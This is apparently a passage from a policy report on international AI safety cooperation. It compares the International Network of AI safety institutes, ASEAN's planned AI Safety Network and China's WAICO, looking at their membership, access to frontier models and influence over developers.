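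The American government described the same document differently. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI with founding the Network and notes that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work. It says American participation is aimed at practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence."

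### The guidance from Seoul

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who don't work for the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines its four parts:

- how to define what an evaluation is for and choose suitable benchmarks
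- how to keep results comparable, both in the settings used to run a model and in the scoring of its answers
- how to improve prompts and tools step by step until the model shows what it can do, which testers call capability elicitation
- how to run tests, keep logs and find faults

The advice on settings and elicitation addresses the problem that led three institutes to get three different reading scores in 2024. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on benchmark testing, so CAISI continued to influence the network after Britain took over as coordinator.

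Three institutes also published their own papers on questions the members had left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard. France's advised testers with little money to start with light tests and to ask what result would change a decision. The papers do not bind the other members, who have still not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be.

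The Network took 20 months to produce this guidance, and models as capable as Claude Mythos appeared in the meantime. The members plan to work on agents next, but their last published joint test of agents is from July 2025.

### Has anyone adopted the methods?

There is no public evidence that a leading developer, a standards body or a regulator has adopted the Network's methods. Vij and colleagues offered developers lessons from the language tests, such as training and testing models on material written in each language instead of translations from English. No developer is known to have changed a model in response. But the guidance from Seoul is only five months old, so the lack of known adopters is weak evidence that it has failed.

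The EU is the Network's most promising route to influencing developers. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already commit to taking account of information from the Network that the AI Office has endorsed, though the Office has not publicly endorsed any. The AI Office also helped run the hacking tests in the third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Staff who learned there how easily a faulty test can hide a capability may now ask developers better questions. If so, the Network's work could affect companies even if none of them adopted its guidance.

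After the second exercise, the members corrected earlier mistakes by using two AI judges instead of one and keeping the judges' verdicts off the sheets where human reviewers recorded their own.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the Network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which would bring more countries into decisions about what to measure. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

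### What members get, and what they don't

Members get practice, contacts and some influence over what the tests cover. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, and its staff co-authored the published report. A small institute would struggle to get that recognition alone.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues coded each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led also ran the models. Britain and Singapore led parts of all three. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada is rich, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the pattern, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The paper recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the exercise to lead. Otherwise, an institute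 can contribute to several tests and still be unable to run one by itself.

Most of what the Network produces is open to non-members, who can read its guidance and use its test data and the software behind it. Only members get a seat at its meetings, including sessions with AI companies. Countries have mostly handled staff exchanges bilaterally. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* describes an agreement that predates the Network, under which Britain and the United States would look into exchanging personnel.

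Access to confidential test results would be a much stronger reason to join, especially for institutes that cannot get the newest models. Adan, Guest and Araujo recommended in 2024 that members share some results, but cautioned that developers might refuse testing if they knew the findings would be shared, and that governments would want to protect anything that affected national security. Both obstacles apply to a model like Mythos. Canada and Japan were members in April 2026, but membership did not get them access to it.

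The Network also has no power to demand access to a model or to act on what it finds. If a joint test showed that a model was dangerous, each government would have to respond under its own law. The EU could order the developer to restrict the model. Most of the others could warn the public and ask the developer to cooperate.

### Britain as a supplier of testing skill

Britain has also been building relationships outside the Network. On 28 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Kendall as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute, which had attracted interest with its evaluation of Mythos. Kendall added that working with middle powers should not be seen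 as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

A more specific agreement followed on 12 November, when Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a plan for the British institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two governments will also explore cooperation on computing and defence. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and sets aside no money.

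Norway is not in the Network, and Germany takes part only through the EU. Bilateral agreements let Britain work with such countries without asking the Network's nine other members to admit them. They also let Britain decide what each partner may see, which matters when a test reveals something useful to hackers.

Britain's expertise is less useful to its partners if it can't get the latest models, and its access depends partly on Washington. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request to keep new models from the institute. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Anthropic had stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1 because of the request, and the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

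Britain can teach Norway how to test a model whatever Washington decides, but the White House has shown that it can interrupt the supply of new findings about the most capable American models just by making a request. This power also limits Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for Britain to act as an "honest broker" on global AI standards, which LBC reports will be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency.

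### Does asking little keep the United States in?

The American office has remained in the Network through a change of president and after dropping "safety" from its own name, perhaps because the obligations of membership are modest. Brookings notes that the Trump administration has endorsed soft commitments on AI while rejecting binding international rules and new governance bodies. The Network fits that preference well because membership requires no ratification, places no limits on developers and takes little more than staff time.

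Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because a member that gained nothing would have no reason to host meetings. Membership also gives the United States a chance to turn its own testing methods into international ones, as NIST openly acknowledges in its account of the February consensus. The Network has never asked its members for anything expensive, so the United States has never had to choose between paying and leaving, and nobody can say which reason matters more.

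American membership gives the other members less than they might have hoped. It did not protect foreign testers from the American restrictions of June and September. Even joint testing is apparently optional, since the United States skipped the third test and remained a member. This roughly fits Barrett's model of treaties, which predicts wide membership when membership requires little.

A shared method could still be valuable if American officials used it when reviewing models before release. Developers would then face similar tests in Washington, London and Brussels, and the results would be easier to compare. But the American testing framework is confidential, so the other nine members cannot check whether the United States follows the practices it helped to write.

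## The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members, and only Singapore also belongs to the International Network of AI safety institutes. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed to create their own safety network, ASEAN AI Safe, open to all members from the start. More than a year later, there is no public sign that it has begun work.

Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) lists the members as Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. None hosts a leading developer. Together they form the world's fifth-largest economy, according to a leaders' statement from ASEAN (2026), so AI companies have a commercial reason to care about the region.

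### What the leaders agreed

The leaders adopted the declaration at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its opening lines, published by ASEAN (2025), express a shared interest in realising AI's potential while reducing its risks. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups, describes the network in *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. CADE lists its tasks as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing different disciplines together and helping governments develop safeguards. The list does not include testing frontier models.

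The network may work with companies, universities, civil society groups and ASEAN's "dialogue partners", the outside powers with which ASEAN has formal relations. These include the United States, China, Japan and the EU. A developer could therefore offer the network early access to a model, but the declaration does not require this.

ASEAN AI Safe ranks low in ASEAN's hierarchy. It supports an existing Working Group on AI Governance and the senior officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings. In January 2026, the ministers gave the working group the lead on AI safety and described the network as a supporting mechanism, according to ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). A warning from the network would probably have to pass through the working group and the senior officials to reach the ministers, and each government would then decide for itself what to do.

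The ministers also wanted to cooperate on areas of AI other than safety, by sharing advice on AI infrastructure, exploring practical uses and setting up "sandboxes" (supervised trials of new products).

### What exists a year later

The declaration left the network's structure and funding to the digital ministers and asked Malaysia, its main sponsor, to bring them a proposal. Malaysia's digital ministry had already run a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL.

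In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the first rollout was expected in early 2026. That December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that the headquarters was still expected to open in early 2026. In January, the ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports. He gave no opening date or budget.

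On 18 July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told an audience in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

| Part of the network | Plan | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Permanent, in Kuala Lumpur | Location announced, but no opening |
| Staff | A dedicated team | No director or staff named |
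| Oversight | A Governing Council of senior officials | No record of a meeting |
| Budget | A "sustainable funding model" set by ministers | No figure published |
| Work programme | Research, training and shared safeguards | None published |
| Tests and guidance | Support for national and regional safeguards | None published |

Some of this may exist inside ministries. But a network meant to spread good practice can't do much of that in private.

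ASEAN's leaders have given more attention to the use of AI than to its dangers. The economic part of their May 2026 statement covers AI tools for small businesses and the region's first shared supercomputer, but does not mention the safety network. The supercomputer can perform 4.2 quadrillion operations a second, so at full speed it would need about 75 years to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. AI training can use less precise arithmetic that runs several times faster, but the machine would still be far too small to train a frontier model. Testing an existing model takes much less computing power, so the supercomputer could be useful to the safety network if the network's staff were allowed to use it.

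In November the leaders adopted another AI declaration, on small businesses. It encourages members to strengthen "voluntary frameworks" in line with their own laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

Slow starts are common in ASEAN. It launched a regional team to respond to cyberattacks in October 2024, and 19 months later its leaders were still welcoming progress in making the team operational. The AI network's delay is weak evidence that members have lost interest, though frontier models have changed a great deal during it.

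### Why it was easy to join

The leaders adopted the declaration together, and no government had to apply to the network or ratify anything. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) lists ten states that are to carry it out. The only ASEAN member not listed is Timor-Leste, which joined on the day the declaration was adopted.

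ASEAN normally decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked a text it disliked. The members also differ widely. Income per person in Singapore is more than 50 times that in Myanmar, and the members' political systems range from electoral democracies to one-party states. A text they could all accept was unlikely to contain a duty to inspect AI models or to punish anyone.

Most members also stood to gain, since countries without a testing institute could hope for training and contacts that they would struggle to arrange alone. ASEAN governments are already familiar with this kind of help from two centres that teach cybersecurity, one run with Japan and the other with Singapore.

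Malaysia gained prestige from the network, which it had made one of its economic priorities as ASEAN chair in 2025. MyDIGITAL called the network a key legacy of that chairmanship. To secure that legacy, Malaysia had to get a declaration adopted before its year ended, but it could leave the budget until later. The chair then passed to the Philippines, which focused its own programme on AI for small businesses. This may explain part of the delay, although Malaysia remained responsible for the secretariat.

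Membership is wide and demands little, as Barrett's model predicts, so signing is almost no evidence of how much any member would spend, or how far it would risk annoying an AI company, to make models safer.

### What the easy terms cost

ASEAN can agree on binding rules when its members expect to profit from them. On 14 November 2026 its economic ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The Business Times' *Manila's Asean year* (2026) describes it as the first region-wide pact of its kind, and Kao calls it legally binding. Its main purpose is to make trade easier by harmonising rules on digital trade, electronic documents and cross-border data flows. It also covers cooperation on AI, which could one day give the safety network a firmer basis.

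Binding safety rules would be harder to agree on, because members could lose investment before they saw any benefit. Several compete for data centres and other investment from American and Chinese technology companies. If Malaysia alone required safety tests before a model's release, it might lose companies to Thailand or Indonesia. A common rule would remove that worry, which is the best argument for acting as a region. But a voluntary network can't impose one, so each government would remain free to undercut the others.

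ASEAN also has no equivalent of the European Commission. Nobody can demand documents from OpenAI on behalf of all 11 members or order a model off the regional market. The market is large, but no regional authority can set conditions for access to it.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that a binding proposal would probably have failed, leaving the region with nothing. They can also point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal powers but still gets access to models. But the British institute earned that access with skilled staff and generous funding, and ASEAN AI Safe has no published budget. If it did hire good testers, online fraud would be an obvious subject for them, since ASEAN's leaders raise it repeatedly in their statements. Developers might well want to know how easily their models help with scams in Thai or Vietnamese.

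There is no public evidence so far that any developer has changed a model, safeguard or release because of the network, and the network has not publicly asked any developer to do so.

### Who followed the earlier guide

ASEAN first issued voluntary AI guidance in February 2024, when it adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, called the guide a "baseline standard" for the region. In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI that runs to 2030.

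The 2024 guide sets out seven principles for organisations that build or use AI, including transparency, fairness and security. It recommends that a company assign responsibility for AI internally, decide how much human involvement each kind of decision needs, manage its data and models carefully, and communicate with the people affected. Singapore's voluntary framework, first published in 2019, has the same four parts. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft of the guide to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment.

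The ASEAN guide's influence on national rules is uneven. Brunei is probably the clearest example, since its 2024 draft national guide keeps close to ASEAN's principles. Malaysia issued national guidelines in September 2024 with seven principles of its own. These overlap with both ASEAN's principles and the OECD's 2019 principles, so the overlap does not show which text Malaysia followed. Indonesia published its ethical guidance in December 2023, two months before the ASEAN guide.

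Vietnam has gone much further. Its AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and places binding duties on companies. It is closer to the EU's approach than to ASEAN's. The voluntary regional guide seems to have been modestly useful, since it helped a small state that had no text of its own and did not stop a larger one from passing a law.

Companies' use of the guide is harder to judge because the guide does not require them to report it. A bank that reviews its lending software more carefully might be following the guide, its national regulator or its own lawyers. The guide was poorly suited to frontier models from the start. The first edition covered traditional AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and the supplement on generative AI came more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. There is no public evidence that a leading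 developer changed a model because of the guide or its supplement.

ASEAN AI Safe could improve on this record without any new legal powers. It could publish which governments and companies have adopted the guide, and test whether their systems follow its recommendations. Publishing the results would put some pressure on those that lag behind. But members would have to accept being compared with one another, which may be uncomfortable in an organisation that runs on consensus.

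### Singapore's link to global work

Singapore already has much of what the regional network lacks. Its AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024, tests models for data leaks, cyber threats, fraud and harmful content, and checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited the institute in October 2026 as a model for other countries. The institute also led parts of all three of the International Network's joint tests.

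Singapore has also brought together researchers from competing countries. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading American developers and academics from China. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the research into three areas:

- assessing risk, which includes measuring dangerous capabilities and predicting how people will use a model
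- building systems that behave as their designers intend
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong

The document argues that rivals can cooperate on some of this work because all of them benefit if nobody's system causes a disaster. It does not assign the research to anyone or fund it. Its main value was probably that Chinese and American researchers agreed on a list of problems when their governments agreed on little.

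Singapore's link to the International Network has brought its neighbours limited benefits. Singapore represents only itself there, so Cambodia has no voice in the network, whereas Germany has one through the EU. Singapore also has no duty to share confidential results with other ASEAN members, and it did not have Claude Mythos to test in spring 2026. It can pass on testing methods more easily than access to the newest models.

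Joint testing most directly benefits the countries whose languages are tested. The joint test of February 2025 included Malay, which is useful to Malaysia and Brunei, but not Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Thai or Vietnamese. In late 2024 Singapore organised a separate exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to provoke culturally biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam took part alongside Singapore. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar did not take part, although outside help would probably make the most difference there.

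Japan may offer some of these countries more practical help. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* reports that Japan agreed in January 2026 to work with Cambodia on a Khmer language model. Many Southeast Asian ministers had told Japan they feared relying too heavily on foreign AI systems. On 17 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). Since Japan also belongs to the International Network, the partnership could become a second route for the network's testing methods. It could also draw attention away from ASEAN AI Safe if Japan prefers to deal with governments one at a time.

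ASEAN's members are also courting China. A day before Takaichi's announcement, Malaysia called for closer work with China on AI governance and safeguards, as reported in The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). An open list of partners lets ASEAN accept help from both sides, but makes it harder for members to agree on a common position. The digital ministers said in January that they wanted a stronger "collective voice" on global AI governance. By September, ASEAN still had no position on either China's WAICO or the American-led Pax Silica, and members were deciding for themselves, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Singapore was considering an invitation to WAICO.

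Singapore has a clearer position on AI safety than ASEAN does. In September its senior minister of state for digital development, Tan Kiat How, said that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on a few practical matters. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that he wanted credible evaluations, agreement on when more capable models need extra safeguards, and shared reports of serious failures. All three would suit a regional network that cannot make law. Laos could learn about a failure in Singapore from a shared incident report without having to adopt Singapore's rules.

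Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and will have a chance to promote this agenda, but the priorities it announced in June were mostly economic. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes plans for shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. Singapore could lend staff to the Kuala Lumpur secretariat at little cost, which would be a better sign of commitment than another declaration.

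### African and Nordic-Baltic cooperation

The African Union, which has 55 members to ASEAN's 11, faces many of the same constraints. Its Executive Council endorsed a non-binding Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) think the strategy could become the basis for a binding agreement. They counted about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

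The African strategy defines risk more broadly than most texts written for frontier models. It covers environmental damage, faults such as bias and poor data protection, wider social effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values and knowledge. This reflects the harms that African governments expect to face first. A water shortage near a data centre may concern them more than a model escaping a test. But the strategy gives developers little reason to change how they build frontier models. Kenya is Africa's only direct link to the International Network, and it has less testing experience to pass on than Singapore.

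Nordic-Baltic cooperation starts from a stronger position because the eight countries are rich by world standards and used to working together. Norway will chair their digital cooperation in 2027 and plans to make the safety of the most advanced AI models its top priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced the plan at a ministers' meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November. The ministers also said in a joint statement that the region relies too much on a few providers of critical digital services.

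Norway's plan is a priority for one year's chairmanship, and like Malaysia's network it could fade when another country takes over. But six of the eight countries belong to the EU, so their experts can report any danger they find in a frontier model to the AI Office, which has the power to act on it. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU, though they normally adopt its single-market laws. Norway can also draw on its November agreement with Britain to share testing practice.

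## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

Seven of ASEAN's 11 members, including Malaysia, have also signed up to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Chinese-led body in Shanghai. Unlike ASEAN's network, WAICO has a host, China, that can give orders to some of the world's most capable AI developers. Nothing in WAICO's first months suggests that China intends to use it to direct those developers.

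### From a proposal to 38 members

In 2023 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which stressed respect for national sovereignty and treated AI as a public good. The following year the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to development and sovereignty. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) traces the resolution to a "Group of Friends" of about 80 countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia.

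Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's yearly AI conference but gave few details about how it would work. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In May 2026, Basu found that developing countries had still not backed China's new institutions. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that no government had formally announced its membership before the signing. On 16 July, 29 states signed the founding agreement. The next day, Xi opened the conference in person for the first time, which probably gave Chinese diplomats a firm deadline.

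Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more states signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the full list of 37. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, classifies Russia as an Asian country.

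| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, west and central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
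| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the organization had 38 founding members. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, did not name the latest one in its report. China evidently still counts states that sign late as founders, so a government had little to lose by waiting.

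SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 states cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40% by ordinary population figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

No member of the EU, NATO or the G7 has joined, nor has Australia or South Korea. India is the only founding member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, to stay out, and it sent a fairly junior delegation to Shanghai. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* attributes the decision to India's worries about Chinese influence over critical technology and its poor relations with Beijing. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* notes that India had also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in February.

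Some of the other absences are more surprising because China courts those countries. Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 37. Nor are the Philippines, Singapore, Timor-Leste or Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the conference. One of these countries could be the unnamed 38th. Even so, WAICO has attracted fewer than half as many participants as the Group of Friends, which asked even less of its participants.

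### What the founding agreement sets up

The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join, which makes WAICO more open than the International Network of AI safety institutes or the Council of Europe's AI convention.

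Much less is public about how the organization will make decisions and fund its work. Summaries of the agreement by SESEC, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026) and the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026), don't explain how the Council votes, how members will share the costs, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. In July the budget and the division of contributions were still undecided, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA*.

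The voting rule matters a lot because the members are so unequal. If the Council decides by consensus, any member, whether Lesotho or China, can formally block a technical guideline. If it decides by majority with one vote per member, the others could outvote China. If votes depend on contributions, as they do at the International Monetary Fund, China would probably control most decisions. But even a rule that favoured small states might not give them much influence, since the host country usually supplies many of the staff and much of the money.

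As of early December 2026, WAICO is mostly a signed agreement and a set of Chinese promises. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Guo said China was the first country to do so and described WAICO as still preparing to operate. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and Kazakhstan has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

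### How much of the mandate concerns safety

SESEC lists three priorities. The first is building AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, including through joint work on open-source software. The third is supporting the UN's work on development and AI governance. RCC adds the more technical functions of harmonising standards and ensuring that different countries' systems work together.

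The general aims include safety, described as reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". None of the three summaries mentions testing models, setting danger thresholds or reporting incidents. The emphasis may have shifted during the preparations. When Li made his proposal, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a body that would set standards for safety, ethics and interoperability, but a year later training and access to technology came first.

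Xi talked about safety at the launch, calling for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. China's position is that AI must stay under human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. That is probably right about who would be in charge. But a government that wants control for political reasons still has reason to fear a system nobody can control, and it might fund some of the same safety research.

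Standards work could also help with safety. China launched an initiative at the conference on trust and interoperability between AI agents. If agents from different companies had to identify themselves in the same way, investigators could more easily trace one that broke into another company's systems. Developing such a standard would take years of detailed work, though, and nobody has announced any staff for WAICO.

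Many members would not see the emphasis on development as a weakness. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first need to be able to use the technology. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, thinks WAICO treats governance largely as a matter of distributing AI to states that lack it (*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, 2026). By that definition, a country can be at risk from having too little AI, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that led Britain to set up a testing institute.

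### What China is offering

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union and other regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service.

The training offer of 1,000 places a year is smaller than it sounds. If the places were spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each country would get seven or eight a year. If China reserved them all for WAICO's other members, each would get about 27. That many trained officials a year could matter a good deal to a small ministry, but would do less for Indonesia or Brazil.

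However, Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, and the cooperation centres are for regional groups that include non-members. India could take part through BRICS without joining WAICO. Since outsiders can have them too, these are not club benefits. So far, only a seat on the Council clearly requires membership.

That seat has some value to governments that have had no part in other rule-making. Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's telecommunications minister, said African countries must not be passive recipients of standards written without them. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the country wants to represent developing countries and help them get fair access to AI, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Africtelegraph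 warns that signing guarantees Cameroon none of these things. What the country receives will depend on which programmes WAICO adopts, who is eligible and what members have to pay.

Chinese models are probably a bigger attraction than anything in the agreement, and they do not depend on it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 just before the conference. Anyone can download and modify it, and it costs much less to use than the leading American models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in the last week of June, 78% more than American models. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its figures show that price-conscious developers like the Chinese models.

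A free model is still of limited use without computers to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and running the model takes more. A bank in Jakarta can afford those chips, but a university in Lesotho would more likely rent access from a company abroad, and could lose that access as easily as foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

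### What the same states can get elsewhere

WAICO appears to require little of its members, judging by the published summaries. None of them mentions a duty to pass a law, protect particular rights or open a domestic AI system to inspection. The agreement's respect for national sovereignty also suggests that it imposes no such duties. The Council of Europe's convention, by comparison, at least requires its members to set up independent oversight.

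Western-led bodies have mostly offered developing countries either few places or strict conditions. The International Network has one African member, Kenya. The EU gives access to its market in return for compliance with its rules, which does not help a ministry looking for engineers. Pax Silica offers countries that the US government trusts a place in supply chains for chips and minerals.

American policy has made China's offer look better. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February that the United States wanted the world to use American technology "from the bottom up", from chips to models. That is a good sales pitch for many countries, since the best American models are better than the Chinese ones. But Basu notes that the Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps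 countries build up their cybersecurity skills. The United States thus gave up some of the low-cost training work that China now advertises. Blablová adds that June's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models may have made China seem the more predictable supplier.

China may not remain a predictable supplier of open models. In August Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the weights of their models. After a ban, people could still use the copies they already had, but these would soon fall behind newer models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes a similar commercial risk. Companies that give away their best models find it hard to charge for them, and Chinese developers are making very little profit. If they ran short of money, they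 might stop giving away their best models even without an order from Beijing.

### Chinese developers have promised nothing through it

WAICO's members are states, and no published provision of its agreement applies to companies. There is no public record of a Chinese developer making a safety commitment through WAICO, delaying a model because of it or giving its Secretariat a model to test. This is to be expected because WAICO has not started work, but its stated priorities do not suggest that developers will make such commitments later either.

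Chinese companies have made safety commitments outside WAICO. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that December. In China, companies must also follow laws on content, algorithms and data. Chinese ministries would decide by themselves whether to restrict downloads of model weights, and that decision would matter more to WAICO's members than anything the Council has done.

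Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and she suggests that WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing. This testing would be most useful before a model is free to download. WAICO's members could also provide testers whom Chinese developers may lack, such as speakers of Kiswahili, a language in which the International Network found safeguards weak. Kenya and Tanzania have both joined WAICO, and Kenyan testers could test Kimi or Qwen with the tasks they wrote for the Network.

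The members probably would not demand tests before release. Most joined to get more AI sooner, and tests could delay the free models they want. The Chinese government would also have to want the tests, since only it can make Chinese companies cooperate. It might want them if importing governments began to worry about unsafe Chinese models, because a credible test would then help exports.

### Representation or Chinese influence

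Supporters of WAICO point out that governments of rich countries have led much of the work on AI safety, and that few African or Central Asian states had any say in it. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries that are falling behind. In PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute contrasts an open organisation that any state can join with an American approach of export controls and exclusive groups. The contrast is too favourable to China, which censors its own internet and restricts data leaving the country, but it is accurate about who may join.

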